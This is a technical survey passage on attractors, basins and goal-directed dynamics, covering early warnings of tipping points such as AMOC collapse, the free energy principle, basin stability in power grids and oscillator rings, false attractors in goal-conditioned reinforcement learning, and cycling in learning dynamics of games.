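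*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of the idea on a whole lake. Small fish that eat zooplankton dominated the lake, which had only 39 adult largemouth bass. The team added 12 bass in 2008 and 30 in 2009, expecting them to eat the small fish so that larger zooplankton could thrive and graze on the algae. A nearby lake where bass already dominated served as a reference. Sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, a sign of algae, every five minutes.

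The added bass produced about 1,280 young in 2009, and by August 2010 the first lake resembled the reference lake in its small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll. The warning signs had appeared more than a year earlier. In parts of 2009 and 2010, chlorophyll varied much more in the first lake than in the reference lake, with a recovery rate close to zero and an autocorrelation close to one.

The reference lake makes weather an unlikely cause of these changes, but the team manipulated only one lake. The signs also appeared while the food web was already reorganizing, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change. Carpenter and colleagues did not establish that the lake crossed a fold. They also say they designed the experiment to make detection as easy as possible, with slow change and frequent measurements.

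In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) located the fold by experiment. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell benefits from its neighbours and a sparse population grows more slowly. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each population to fresh sucrose, keeping one cell in 750 at a dilution factor of 750. Populations above a critical density settled at a stable level, and those below it died out. As the dilution factor rose, the stable level and the critical density moved closer until they met at the fold, at a dilution factor of about 1,600.

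The team then followed at least 46 replicate populations at each dilution factor for five days. As the dilution factor approached the fold, the standard deviation of the density more than doubled, and its ratio to the mean rose more than fourfold. The autocorrelation time increased from under two days to over a week. Another proposed warning sign, the skewness of the fluctuations, didn't change systematically. A direct test confirmed that the basin also shrank. After a day in salty medium, populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones went extinct. *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions* reproduces the trends from the original data.

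This is much better evidence for critical slowing down before a fold than the lake experiment provides. But the team could compare dozens of copies of the same population, while people who monitor a lake or the climate have only one history and must estimate the statistics from a stretch of it as conditions change.

### False alarms

Critical slowing down signals weakening stability, which doesn't always end in a collapse. In the earlier example x′ = εx − x³, the return rate also falls to zero as ε rises to zero, but the attractor then splits into two that gradually move apart. Kefi et al. (2013) compared ecosystem models with catastrophic and non-catastrophic transitions and found that variance and autocorrelation can rise before both.

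Variance can also rise because the noise gets stronger, and autocorrelation can rise because the noise becomes more persistent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that outside shocks can produce false warnings and large measurement errors or rapid change can hide real ones. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* that the methods are much less useful on ordinary lake records.

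### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The most prominent dispute over early warnings concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), which carries warm, salty surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. If it weakens, less salt reaches the northern Atlantic. The surface water there becomes lighter and sinks less easily, which weakens the circulation further. In simple models, this feedback produces a second stable state with a weak or reversed circulation.

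In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen extrapolated the rising variance and autocorrelation of North Atlantic sea-surface temperatures and forecast a collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation around the middle of the century. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026), which applies machine learning to temperature and salinity, also puts the transition before mid-century.

Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, explains why such dates are unreliable. The extrapolation assumes that the measured quantity follows the standard equation for a fold, but this may be true only very close to the tipping point. Direct measurements of the AMOC cover only about two decades, so researchers use temperatures as a substitute, and different substitutes show different trends. Lohmann also builds a model in which water sinks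 in two regions that can shut down separately, and finds that one can't tell from a warning whether a partial or a full collapse is coming. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) cites modelling in which the indicators rise even though the circulation has only one stable state.

*No critical slowing down in the Atlantic Overturning Circulation* (Boers, 2026) defends the signal, but not a date. None of 27 climate models shows critical slowing down in the temperature index between 1850 and 2014, but the observed record does. Boers concludes that no process unrelated to the AMOC produces the signal in the models, so the observed signal probably comes from a change in the AMOC. The inference is reasonable if the models include every other process that could matter. It doesn't rule out artefacts from changes in how people measured sea temperatures, which the ocean models wouldn't reproduce.

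At a workshop in June 2026, 61 experts broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken and that early-warning statistics are "not yet fit for purpose" for detecting an approaching tipping point. They disagreed about whether the AMOC has already weakened and whether realistic warming can tip it (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*).

The rate of warming may matter as much as its amount. van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in one climate model:

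| Rise in CO₂ per year | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5 parts per million | AMOC stable up to 5.5°C of warming |
| 2.5 parts per million | Collapse begins at about 2.0°C |
| 5 parts per million | Collapse begins at about 2.0°C |

The recent real-world rate is about 2.6 parts per million. Under slow warming, the surface and deep waters become lighter together, so surface water can still sink. Under fast warming, the surface becomes lighter first. If this is right, no single temperature threshold exists, and a warning based on the weakening of a quasi-static attractor may miss the danger. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) similarly finds that the size of the forcing, its rate and noise together determine the chance of tipping in an AMOC model.

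But the outcome of the warming experiment depended on how much fresh water the researchers added to the North Atlantic. They added 0.45 million cubic metres per second because they consider the uncorrected model too stable. Under a medium-emissions scenario, the circulation collapsed with this amount but recovered with 0.18 million. They also don't know whether the collapsed state is permanent.

In November 2026, Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks asked in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* whether the AMOC might instead collapse too easily in the latest generation of models. Under the highest emissions, the deep circulation vanishes in every model whose run continues to the year 2300. Yet observations show no significant downward trend, and some of the models respond too strongly to greenhouse gases. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks propose checks on each step that leads to the collapse,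 but don't claim that the models are wrong.

### The free energy principle

According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, anything that keeps its form despite random disturbance has a random pullback attractor, a set of states that it keeps returning to. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) cite Crauel and Flandoli on such attractors in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. If a thing visits its states with a steady probability density p, one can define the "surprise" of a state as −ln p, and the thing tends to return from surprising states to more probable ones.

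The principle then divides the world into internal states, external states and a *Markov blanket* between them. Given the blanket's state, the internal and external states are statistically independent. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr conclude that anything that reaches such a steady state can be construed as performing a basic kind of Bayesian inference about its surroundings.

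The attractor claim by itself implies little about goals. Surprise summarizes where the system spends its time, so saying that the system moves towards less surprising states doesn't explain why it tends towards them, just as Massera's V doesn't explain convergence. A pullback attractor also doesn't guarantee a steady density. The dog's attractor keeps moving, so the dog never visits positions with fixed frequencies.

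Other objections concern the step to inference. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that Friston's publications define a Markov blanket in two ways, one based on which variables influence which in the equations and the other on statistical independence in the steady state. Nobody had established how the two definitions were related.

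A small example shows that they can differ. Let b be the blanket, and let it drive an internal variable i and an external variable e:

b′ = −b, i′ = −i + b, e′ = −e + b,

with independent noise of equal strength in each. Neither i nor e influences the other. But both still carry traces of b's past, which its present value doesn't fully reveal, so even when b is known they have a correlation of 0.2.

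Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined simple linear systems out of equilibrium and found that the required independence holds only for a narrow range of parameters. They also objected that the argument equates the change in a system's average state with the average of its changes, though the two aren't equal in general. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) raises the problem of blankets for two standard models. In a reply to Aguilera and colleagues, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa accepted that limited coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket and derived conditions under which it does. Biehl and colleagues note that their objections don't affect models that assume an agent that minimizes free energy, but such models can't show that everything that persists is such an agent.

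## Systems with several attractors, 2006 onward

Many systems have more than one attractor. The square-root program can end at −√2, for example, and a stem cell can take either of two fates. If such a system has a goal, we can identify it in at least four ways: count all the attractors together as the goal, choose the one with the largest basin, choose the one where the system spends most of its time under noise, or ask what a designer intended.

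### A wide well and a deep one

Suppose that a ball moves straight downhill on a track between walls at x = 0 and x = 10. The height of the track is

V = |x − 4|/4 up to x = 8, and V = 3|x − 9| − 2 from there on.

A ridge at x = 8 separates a wide, shallow well around x = 4 from a narrow, deep one around x = 9. The ridge is 1 above the bottom of the wide well and 3 above the bottom of the narrow one.

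In *The ground of optimization*, Flint says the target of a ball in a valley is the set of all the valley's low points. On this track, that set is {4, 9}, and the ball reaches it from every start except the ridge. This seems to conflict with Flint's claim that rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system. The balls always come to rest somewhere, and the set of all resting arrangements is tiny compared with the set of all positions and velocities. A push changes which arrangement they end in, but a push can also change which low point the ball in the valley reaches. Flint doesn't explain why the low points can form a single target but the resting arrangements can't.

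The attractor at x = 4 has the largest basin, and 80 per cent of evenly spread starting points lead to it. But under weak noise (ε = 0.25), the ball spends 99.6 per cent of its time in the narrow well around x = 9, because it takes about 440 units of time on average to get from 4 to 9 and about 116,000 to get back. At ε = 2, the ridge between the wells has little effect, and the ball spends 69 per cent of its time in the wide well around x = 4.

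A designer might have wanted the ball to stop at 4, at 9, or at 6, where it never rests. Measurements of the ball's motion cannot show which position the designer wanted.

### The chance of surviving a push

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed the volume of an attractor's basin as a measure of its stability. To estimate this *basin stability*, one draws random states from a chosen region of the state space, runs the system from each and counts how many reach the attractor. If the true share is S, the standard error after T trials is

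√(S(1 − S)/T).

The standard error is largest when S is ½, so with 500 trials it is at most about 0.022. It doesn't depend on the number of variables, which makes the method practical for large networks. But 500 trials would probably miss a basin that fills only a thousandth of the region.

Basin stability can detect a danger that the speed of recovery doesn't reveal. Menck and colleagues give a simple model of the Amazon, where C is the share of land under forest:

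C′ = r(1 − C)C − xC if C is above a threshold, and C′ = −xC below it.

With r = 1 and x = 0.2, the forest settles at C = 0.8 and recovers from small losses at a rate of 0.8. If a drier climate raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.7, the forest's basin shrinks from 80 per cent of the possible range to 30 per cent. But the recovery rate stays the same, so critical slowing down would give no warning.

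Menck and colleagues interpret the volume of a basin both as the chance of reaching its attractor from a random start and as the chance of returning there after a random push. The two are equal only if a push is equally likely to move the system to any state in the chosen region, wherever it was before, and most pushes don't meet this condition. Suppose that each push on the track moves the ball by up to 5 in either direction, with every distance equally likely, and that the walls stop it. A ball resting at 4 then returns there after 90 per cent of pushes, and a ball resting at 9 after 60 per cent. If all the pushes are to the right, the figures are 80 and 100 per cent, so the ranking reverses. If no push is larger than 1, the ball always returns to where it was resting.

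*The Kuramoto model in complex networks* (2015) makes this choice explicit by defining basin stability as

S = ∫ χ(x) ρ(x) dx,

where χ is 1 inside the basin and 0 outside, and ρ is the probability density of the states that pushes lead to. A figure for basin stability therefore describes an attractor together with a distribution of pushes. Menck and colleagues tried several sampling regions in their main example and found no qualitative difference, but this has to be checked for each system.

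The measure also does not account for how close the nearest edge of the basin is. *Basin stability and limit cycles in a conceptual model for climate tipping* (2020) warns that the measure has limits when basins have very peculiar shapes. The riddled basins described earlier are an extreme case.

### Power grids

All the generators in a power grid have to turn in step. Engineers make this state stable against small disturbances, but a short circuit can push the grid into the basin of a state where some generators run at the wrong frequency.

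According to the standard theory of small disturbances, networks of oscillators synchronize best when their links are random. Real power grids and nervous systems are much more regular. Menck and colleagues simulated networks of 100 chaotic oscillators and found that basin stability fell as they rewired more of the links at random. They conjecture that real networks are a compromise between stability against small disturbances and basin stability. Their evidence is that four neural networks and four power grids have an intermediate structure, which fits the conjecture but doesn't show what caused that structure.

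Later studies disturbed one node of a power grid at a time. Schultz et al. (2014) report that nodes next to "dead trees", branches connected to the rest of the grid by a single line, have much lower basin stability. In simulations of the 236-node Northern European grid, adding 27 lines to join such branches back to the network lifted every node in the lowest stability class out of it, but made two other nodes less stable. The model left out most engineering detail, and its generators were placed at random. Schultz et al. also found that triangles of connected nodes help stabilize a grid.

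### Basins with tentacles

A ring of identical oscillators shows how misleading a test near the attractor can be. Oscillator i has a phase θᵢ, and its two neighbours pull on it:

θᵢ′ = sin(θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ) + sin(θᵢ₋₁ − θᵢ).

The oscillators can settle in step, or in a *twisted state*, where the phase changes by the same amount from each oscillator to the next and makes q full turns around the ring. With n oscillators, a twisted state is stable if |q| is below n/4. A ring of 83 therefore has 41 attractors, counting the in-step state (q = 0).

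In 2006 Daniel Wiley, Steven Strogatz and Michelle Girvan ran such rings from random starts and found basin sizes proportional to e^(−kq²). Delabays, Tyloo and Jacquod later calculated the distance from each twisted state to the nearest saddle on its basin's boundary, treated the basin as a cube of that size, and concluded that basin sizes fall as e^(−4|q|).

Zhang and Strogatz (2021), in *Basins with Tentacles*, showed that the cubes were the problem. For 83 oscillators, cubes based on the distance at which random pushes first leave each basin fill at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. Almost all of each basin lies farther from its attractor than the point where a straight path outward first leaves the basin. A path that continues in the same direction often enters the basin again. They compare the basin to an octopus, with a compact head around the attractor and long tentacles that hold nearly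 all the volume.

Zhang and Strogatz also give a general reason to expect this. If every basin fitted inside a cube with sides 90 per cent as long as those of the state space, each would fill at most 0.9ⁿ of an n-dimensional space. In 83 dimensions, covering the space would take about 6,300 such basins, and the ring has only 41, so some basins must stretch further. A basin can do this without tentacles, since a single attractor can have the whole space as its basin, but they expect tentacles in most high-dimensional systems with a modest number of attractors.

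*The size of the sync basin resolved* (Groisman, De Vita and colleagues, 2025) explains the e^(−kq²) law. The number of turns, q, can change only when two neighbours are exactly half a turn apart, and this stops happening soon after the start, before distant oscillators can affect one another. The final q is therefore a sum of many nearly independent contributions, which follows a bell curve. Part of this argument isn't rigorous.

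Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, proved the whole picture for a modified ring, where the pull between neighbours keeps growing until they are half a turn apart. The number of turns then never changes, so counting the turns in the starting phases gives the outcome. With 10,000 oscillators, the basin of q = 0 is the largest but fills only about 1.4 per cent of the state space. If distance is the square root of the summed squares of the phase changes, in radians, the basin's nearest edge is 2.2 from its attractor, and turning two neighbours a quarter-turn each in opposite directions reaches it. In a typical direction from the attractor, the first edge is roughly 50 away. Most of the basin is about 181 away, and a straight line from the attractor to a random state in the basin crosses some 2,500 basin boundaries. Nobody has proved which of these geometric results hold for the original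 ring.

The ring is therefore robust once it reaches its attractor, but not on the way there. At a random start, about 32 of the 10,000 pairs of neighbours are within 0.01 radians of being half a turn apart, so moving one suitable oscillator by 0.01 radians changes the final q. No single twisted state meets Flint's requirement of robustness in flight, but the set of all of them does. Grouping them makes sense if the oscillators only have to share a frequency, but not if they have to be in step, which happens only at q = 0.

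Some basins in large systems have no tentacles. *Rare but stable* (2026) describes a model of oscillators that also move, in which each responds to the average of all the others. Some of the model's attractors have compact basins that random starts rarely reach. The paper attributes the tentacles of the ring's basins to local rearrangements, which can't happen when oscillators are coupled through an average.

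Numerical evidence about basins can also be misleading. Groisman cites work by Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani on packed spheres, in which standard optimization programs assigned starting states to the wrong basins and produced fractal patterns that the true basins don't have.

### Attractors nobody wanted

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as attractors. In a common version, each unit is +1 or −1, and the connection between two units is stronger the more often they agree across the stored patterns. Units update one at a time to match the sign of the weighted sum of the others. A damaged pattern then tends to return to the stored one, but the network also has attractors that nobody chose to store. The negative of every stored pattern is an attractor, because flipping all the units leaves their agreements unchanged. In a large network with few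 random patterns, another attractor forms from any three stored patterns by giving each unit the value it has in at least two of them. The network has an energy that never rises as units update, and these mixtures have a higher energy than the stored patterns. But a stored pattern and its negative have exactly the same energy and equally large basins, so they differ only in which one the designer intended to store.

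Learned behaviour can also have unwanted attractors. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained small neural networks to reach any requested cell of a grid, with a reward only on arrival. After training, the agent always steps to the neighbouring cell to which the network assigns the highest value for that goal, so each cell has exactly one successor. Because the grid is finite, every path ends at the goal, in a cycle, or at a false fixed point where the agent stays put, for example by walking into a wall.

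Dash traced the path from every cell for every goal, so the basin sizes are exact counts. The study covered five settings with 20 training runs in each, for a total of 7,760 combinations of run and goal. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates a cell's value from the next cell's value, while Monte Carlo learning uses the outcome of the whole attempt.

| Setting | Goal's basin covers at least 75% of cells | One unwanted basin dominates | Several basins split the grid | Mixed |
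|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8, TD | 34.1% | 50.8% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| 8×8, TD, more practice on edge goals | 35.2% | 54.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| 8×8, Monte Carlo | 5.7% | 46.4% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| 12×12, TD | 9.6% | 64.9% | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| 8×8 with walls and a narrow passage, TD | 11.0% | 36.7% | 49.3% | 3.0% |

Across all settings, the goal's basin dominated in 17.4 per cent of cases and a single unwanted basin in 54.1 per cent, while 24.5 per cent were fragmented. In the first setting, the agents reached the goal from 44 per cent of starts on average, but runs ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. One run succeeded in 49 per cent of its last 100 training episodes but only 26 per cent of the final tests. Random exploratory moves during training may have helped that agent escape false attractors.

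Checking whether the cells next to the goal led into it was useful mainly for predicting failure. If none do, no path can reach the goal. In the first setting, Dash predicted a success rate below 25 per cent whenever at most half of the neighbouring cells led into the goal. This rule identified 93 per cent of such failures, and 92 per cent of its predictions of failure were correct. The check was less reliable for predicting success. In 322 combinations, all four neighbouring cells led into the goal, but the agent succeeded from fewer than three quarters of the starts.

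If all the attractors together were the target, all of these policies would succeed, since every path ends at some attractor. If the target were the attractor with the largest basin, it would often be a false fixed point or a cycle. These outcomes count as failures only because Dash knows which cell each agent was asked to reach. An observer who didn't know this could request different cells and see whether the attractors move with the request, but this would work poorly for these policies because the requested goal so rarely dominates.

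The grids are small and fully predictable, and each network had only 500 training episodes, so the percentages don't indicate how often well-trained agents acquire false goals. The 12×12 grid also supplies 37 per cent of the combinations, so it strongly affects the overall figures. Dash notes that continuous states or random policies would require an approximate version of the method, because one could no longer follow every state to its end.

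## Cycling in learning and games, 2018 onward

The last section described unwanted attractors in single systems. When several optimizers act on one another, the combined system can converge to a state that none of them is optimizing for, or never settle. Game theorists have had examples since 1964. The problem became more pressing in the 2010s, when machine-learning researchers began training neural networks against each other.

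### Two players going round in circles

Let one player choose x to lower the product xy, and another choose y to raise it. If both continuously follow the slope of xy, then

x′ = −y, y′ = x.

The rate of change of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so every path is a circle around the origin. The frictionless weight on a spring follows the same circles in the opposite direction. The origin is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a state where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Like the weight, the pair doesn't recover from a push, so it isn't an optimizing system by Flint's definition.

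In practice players usually move in steps. If both move at the same time with a step size of 0.1, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x, which multiplies x² + y² by 1.01. The distance from the origin therefore grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps and about 145 in 1,000. If the players take turns, with the second responding to the first's new position, the point (x, y) stays on an ellipse.

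### Splitting the Jacobian

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, separate the part of such motion that turns from the part that approaches or recedes. Each player i controls some variables and tries to lower a loss ℓᵢ. Let ξ be the list of the slopes of each player's loss in that player's own variables, so that the state w moves at the rate −ξ(w). The game's Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of ξ. Like any square matrix, it is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

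S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2.

Near an equilibrium at zero, w′ is approximately −Jw, where J is the sum of a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A. Since w · Aw is always zero, A turns the state without changing its distance from the equilibrium, and |w|² changes at the rate −2w · Sw. In the xy game, S is zero, so the state only turns.

If A is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game a *potential game*, and the players together descend a single function. Lowering that function needn't lower any player's own loss. Suppose two factories choose outputs x and y, with losses ½(x − 1)² + 3y and ½(y − 1)² + 3x. Together they descend ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − 1)² and settle at (1, 1), where each loses 3. The pair is an optimizing system with a robust target, even though each factory would lose only ½ at (0, 0).

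If S is zero everywhere, the game is *Hamiltonian*, and ½|ξ|² never changes. Hamiltonian games overlap with *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but the two classes are not the same. If one player chooses x to lower x² + y² and the other chooses y to raise it, the game is zero-sum but not Hamiltonian. The players together descend x² − y², and y goes to infinity without turning.

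Most games have both parts, and rotation doesn't rule out convergence. Adding friction c > 0 to the xy game gives

x′ = −cx − y, y′ = x − cy.

Every path now spirals into the origin, and x² + y² is a strict Lyapunov function because it falls at the rate 2c(x² + y²). But the rotation lowers the limit on step size. With c = 0.1, simultaneous steps converge only if they are smaller than about 0.198. Without the rotation, any step below 20 would work.

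Convergence doesn't guarantee that the players are satisfied either. Let the losses be (3/2)x² + 2xy for the first player and −½y² − 2xy for the second, so that

x′ = −3x − 2y, y′ = 2x + y.

Both eigenvalues are −1, so the origin is asymptotically stable and therefore an attractor for the pair. But when x is zero, the second player's loss is −½y², so y = 0 is the worst choice that player could make. If the state starts at (0, 1), y first rises to about 1.21 as the second player moves away from the origin. Meanwhile x falls, which reverses the slope of the second player's loss and brings y back toward zero.

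The split also depends on the units. If we measure y in units twice as large, the circles of the xy game become ellipses and S is no longer zero, although the motion is the same. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019), a later version of the 2018 paper, notes that rotating or reflecting the coordinates preserves the split. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) objects that the split has no intrinsic geometrical meaning, and that one can't generally write a game as a potential game plus a Hamiltonian one. Finite games do have a decomposition of this kind. *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* (2024) describes its two extremes as games where the players' interests align fully and games where they conflict completely.

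### Turning circles into spirals

Several corrections add the friction that the xy game lacks. Balduzzi and colleagues' *symplectic gradient adjustment* adds a multiple of Aᵀξ to ξ. In the xy game, Aᵀξ is (x, y), so the correction pulls both variables directly towards the origin.

The *extragradient method*, which dates from 1976, takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and then applies those slopes from the original position. For the xy game with step size η, this replaces

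x with (1 − η²)x − ηy, and y with (1 − η²)y + ηx.

With η = 0.1, the distance from the origin shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps, whereas ordinary steps would increase it to 1.64 times that value. *Optimistic* methods avoid the trial step by guessing the next slope as twice the present slope minus the previous one. In this game they shrink the distance by almost the same amount. The system's state then has to include the previous slope.

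*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists both methods among those that provably converge to Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. Neither solves the general problem. Balduzzi and colleagues note that in more general settings optimistic mirror descent converges only to *coarse correlated equilibria*, which are probability distributions over joint choices from which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice.

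### Learning without settling

In *fictitious play*, an older learning rule, each player assumes that the others will choose each option as often as they have so far, and picks the best reply. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that this needn't lead to an equilibrium. In a simple version of Shapley's game, two players each choose one of three places on a circle. The first player earns 1 by matching the second, the second earns 1 by being one place ahead of the first, and otherwise they earn nothing. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds. But if they match, the second player gains by moving ahead, and then the first gains by catching up. Play keeps cycling through the same six combinations, staying longer at each one.

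The players earn more in total by cycling than at the equilibrium, since one of them earns 1 at every point of the cycle, while their combined average at the equilibrium is only ⅔. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026), many people had believed that learning was the natural justification for expecting Nash equilibria, until Shapley's example overturned this belief.

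Zero-sum games can cycle under smoother rules too. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Let p and q be the players' probabilities of choosing heads. Under the *replicator dynamics*, the probability of an option grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average. With stakes of 1, this gives

p′ = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1), q′ = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

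The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. It is 1/16 at the equilibrium p = q = ½ and smaller everywhere else, so no other starting point leads to the equilibrium.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove this for a large family of learning rules that includes the replicator dynamics. The players add up the payoffs that each option would have earned and favour the options with the highest totals, with a penalty that keeps them from switching too abruptly. If a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every option, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The rules preserve volume in the space of payoff differences, and a conserved quantity like the product above keeps each path in a bounded region, so the result follows from Poincaré's recurrence theorem. If no equilibrium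 uses every option, the players gradually abandon the options that appear in no equilibrium and usually keep cycling among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomizes in it.

Each player still does well as measured by *regret*, the average amount by which a player falls short of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that under these rules regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. So every player can succeed at learning while the group never settles. The cycling persists when the penalty function changes, but it relies on exact conservation, so like the frictionless oscillator it isn't structurally stable.

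### Rules that cannot always reach equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, prove that no *uncoupled* rule can find the equilibrium of every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment can depend on everyone's current choices but not on the other players' payoffs.

A one-dimensional version shows the main step. Suppose that the first player wants x to equal 2y and the second wants y to equal 2x, so that the only equilibrium is at zero. In a different game, the first player might have the same payoff while the second simply wants y to be 0.01. The equilibrium there is (0.02, 0.01), so a rule that works for every game must bring x to 2y and leave it there. The first player can't tell the two games apart, so the rule must do the same in the original game. The same argument applies to the second player. Near zero the rule is then

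x′ = −a(x − 2y), y′ = −b(y − 2x),

with a and b positive. With a = b = 1 this is the earlier pair of variables that are stable separately but run away together, and the same happens for any positive a and b. Hart and Mas-Colell let each player choose a point in a disc, because on a bounded line the game would have to have a second equilibrium.

They also prove the result for a three-player game that James Jordan introduced in 1993, in which each player wants to differ from the next. In this game, uncoupledness makes the diagonal of the Jacobian zero, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and can't all have negative real parts.

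The theorem assumes that the rule is smooth, that nearby states approach the equilibrium exponentially, and that the rule must work for every game near the example. Some uncoupled rules do work for special families, such as two-player zero-sum games, where players can infer each other's payoffs from their own. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that random experimentation and a memory of the last two periods are enough to reach a non-random equilibrium almost surely whenever one exists.

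Milionis and colleagues drop the requirement of uncoupledness, letting each player's rule depend on the other players' payoffs. They study a game in which each player has three options and the equilibria form a closed loop of six segments in a four-dimensional space. They prove that, for this game, the equilibria are never exactly the chain-recurrent states under any continuous, deterministic rule without memory. A state is chain-recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps.

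If the two sets were the same, the loop would attract every state. An attractor that attracts every state must have the same holes as the whole space, as measured by an invariant called the *Conley index*. The loop has a hole but the space of strategies does not, so some other states must stay away from the loop forever.

The theorem is limited in scope because almost no games have a continuum of equilibria like this one. Milionis and colleagues describe a rule that converges in any *nondegenerate* game, which has finitely many equilibria. Under this rule, the players' strategies move straight towards one chosen equilibrium and slow to a halt at any equilibrium on the way. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that moving straight to one chosen equilibrium reaches it from every start, even in the game with the loop. But this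 rule can't satisfy the theorem's strict notion of convergence, which treats all the equilibria on the loop alike.

Milionis and colleagues also give a version for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. It covers a set of games with positive volume, for ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But it requires the chain-recurrent states to be exactly the set of approximate equilibria. In most of these games, the straight-line rule still reaches an exact equilibrium, and therefore an approximate one.

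The straight-line rule's weakness is that someone has to find the equilibrium before anyone moves. This problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if some rule converges in every game and players can always calculate their next move quickly, then P equals PPAD, even if the rule takes exponentially many steps. Fast methods would then exist for every problem in PPAD. They prove the conjecture for the straight-line rule. They also prove that if a rule's steps and its Lyapunov function can both be computed quickly, then PPAD equals CLS, a class that researchers think is smaller. The general conjecture is open, and they give a reason to think that the usual kind of proof won't settle it.

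### Attractors as a game's outcome

In 2019 Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed defining the meaning of a game as whatever the players' learning leads to, instead of as its Nash equilibria. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) expresses this meaning as a function that takes a probability distribution over starting strategies and returns the probability of ending at each attractor, which is that attractor's basin stability.

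To find the attractors without following every path, they draw a *preference graph*. Its nodes are the combinations of non-random choices. An arrow joins two nodes that differ only in one player's choice and points to the one that player prefers. A *sink equilibrium* is a group of nodes that no arrow leaves and in which following arrows can take you from any node to any other. In Shapley's game, the six-step cycle is the only sink equilibrium. A computer can find sink equilibria in almost linear time. Biggar and Shames had proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, so there are finitely many attractors, and had conjectured that each contains exactly one.

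Biggar and Papadimitriou disprove the conjecture with a two-player game that has two sink equilibria but only one attractor. Each arrow represents a switch by only one player, but under the replicator dynamics both change at once. This simultaneous change takes the players from some nodes of a sink equilibrium to mixtures outside it. Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a condition, checkable on small parts of the game, under which the sink equilibria of a two-player game determine the attractors.

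In 2026 they proved that a cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamics if it is a sink equilibrium, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. This covers both Shapley's and Jordan's games. Their paper also gives a fast test of whether a cycle is stable, and the result is the same for the replicator dynamics as for a continuous form of fictitious play. This partly addresses the concern that the outcome of a game would depend on the learning rule. However, many stable cycles aren't asymptotically stable, because they attract nearby starting points where the players use every option, but not all those where a player never uses one of them. Milnor's definition of an attractor suits these cycles better.

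The proposal can also give very little information. In Matching Pennies, the only attractor of the replicator dynamics is the whole strategy space, so the proposal rules out no outcomes. The Nash equilibrium at least gives the long-run average of each player's choices.

### Rock, paper, scissors in the laboratory

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) tested whether people cycle as these models predict. They ran 11 sessions with eight people each. Each group played five blocks of five three-minute periods, and each person earned payoffs against the group's average strategy. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every mixture of the three options would currently earn.

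All the games had the same equilibrium, with probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½ and a payoff of 48. In the unstable game, a win added 12, 12 or 6 points to the payoff for a tie, and a loss took away 60, 60 or 30. The stable game swapped these gains and losses. If people gradually move towards the best reply, play should spiral into the equilibrium when the product of the gains exceeds the product of the losses, and otherwise spiral out to a triangular cycle. A third game was also unstable, but play should cycle in the opposite direction.

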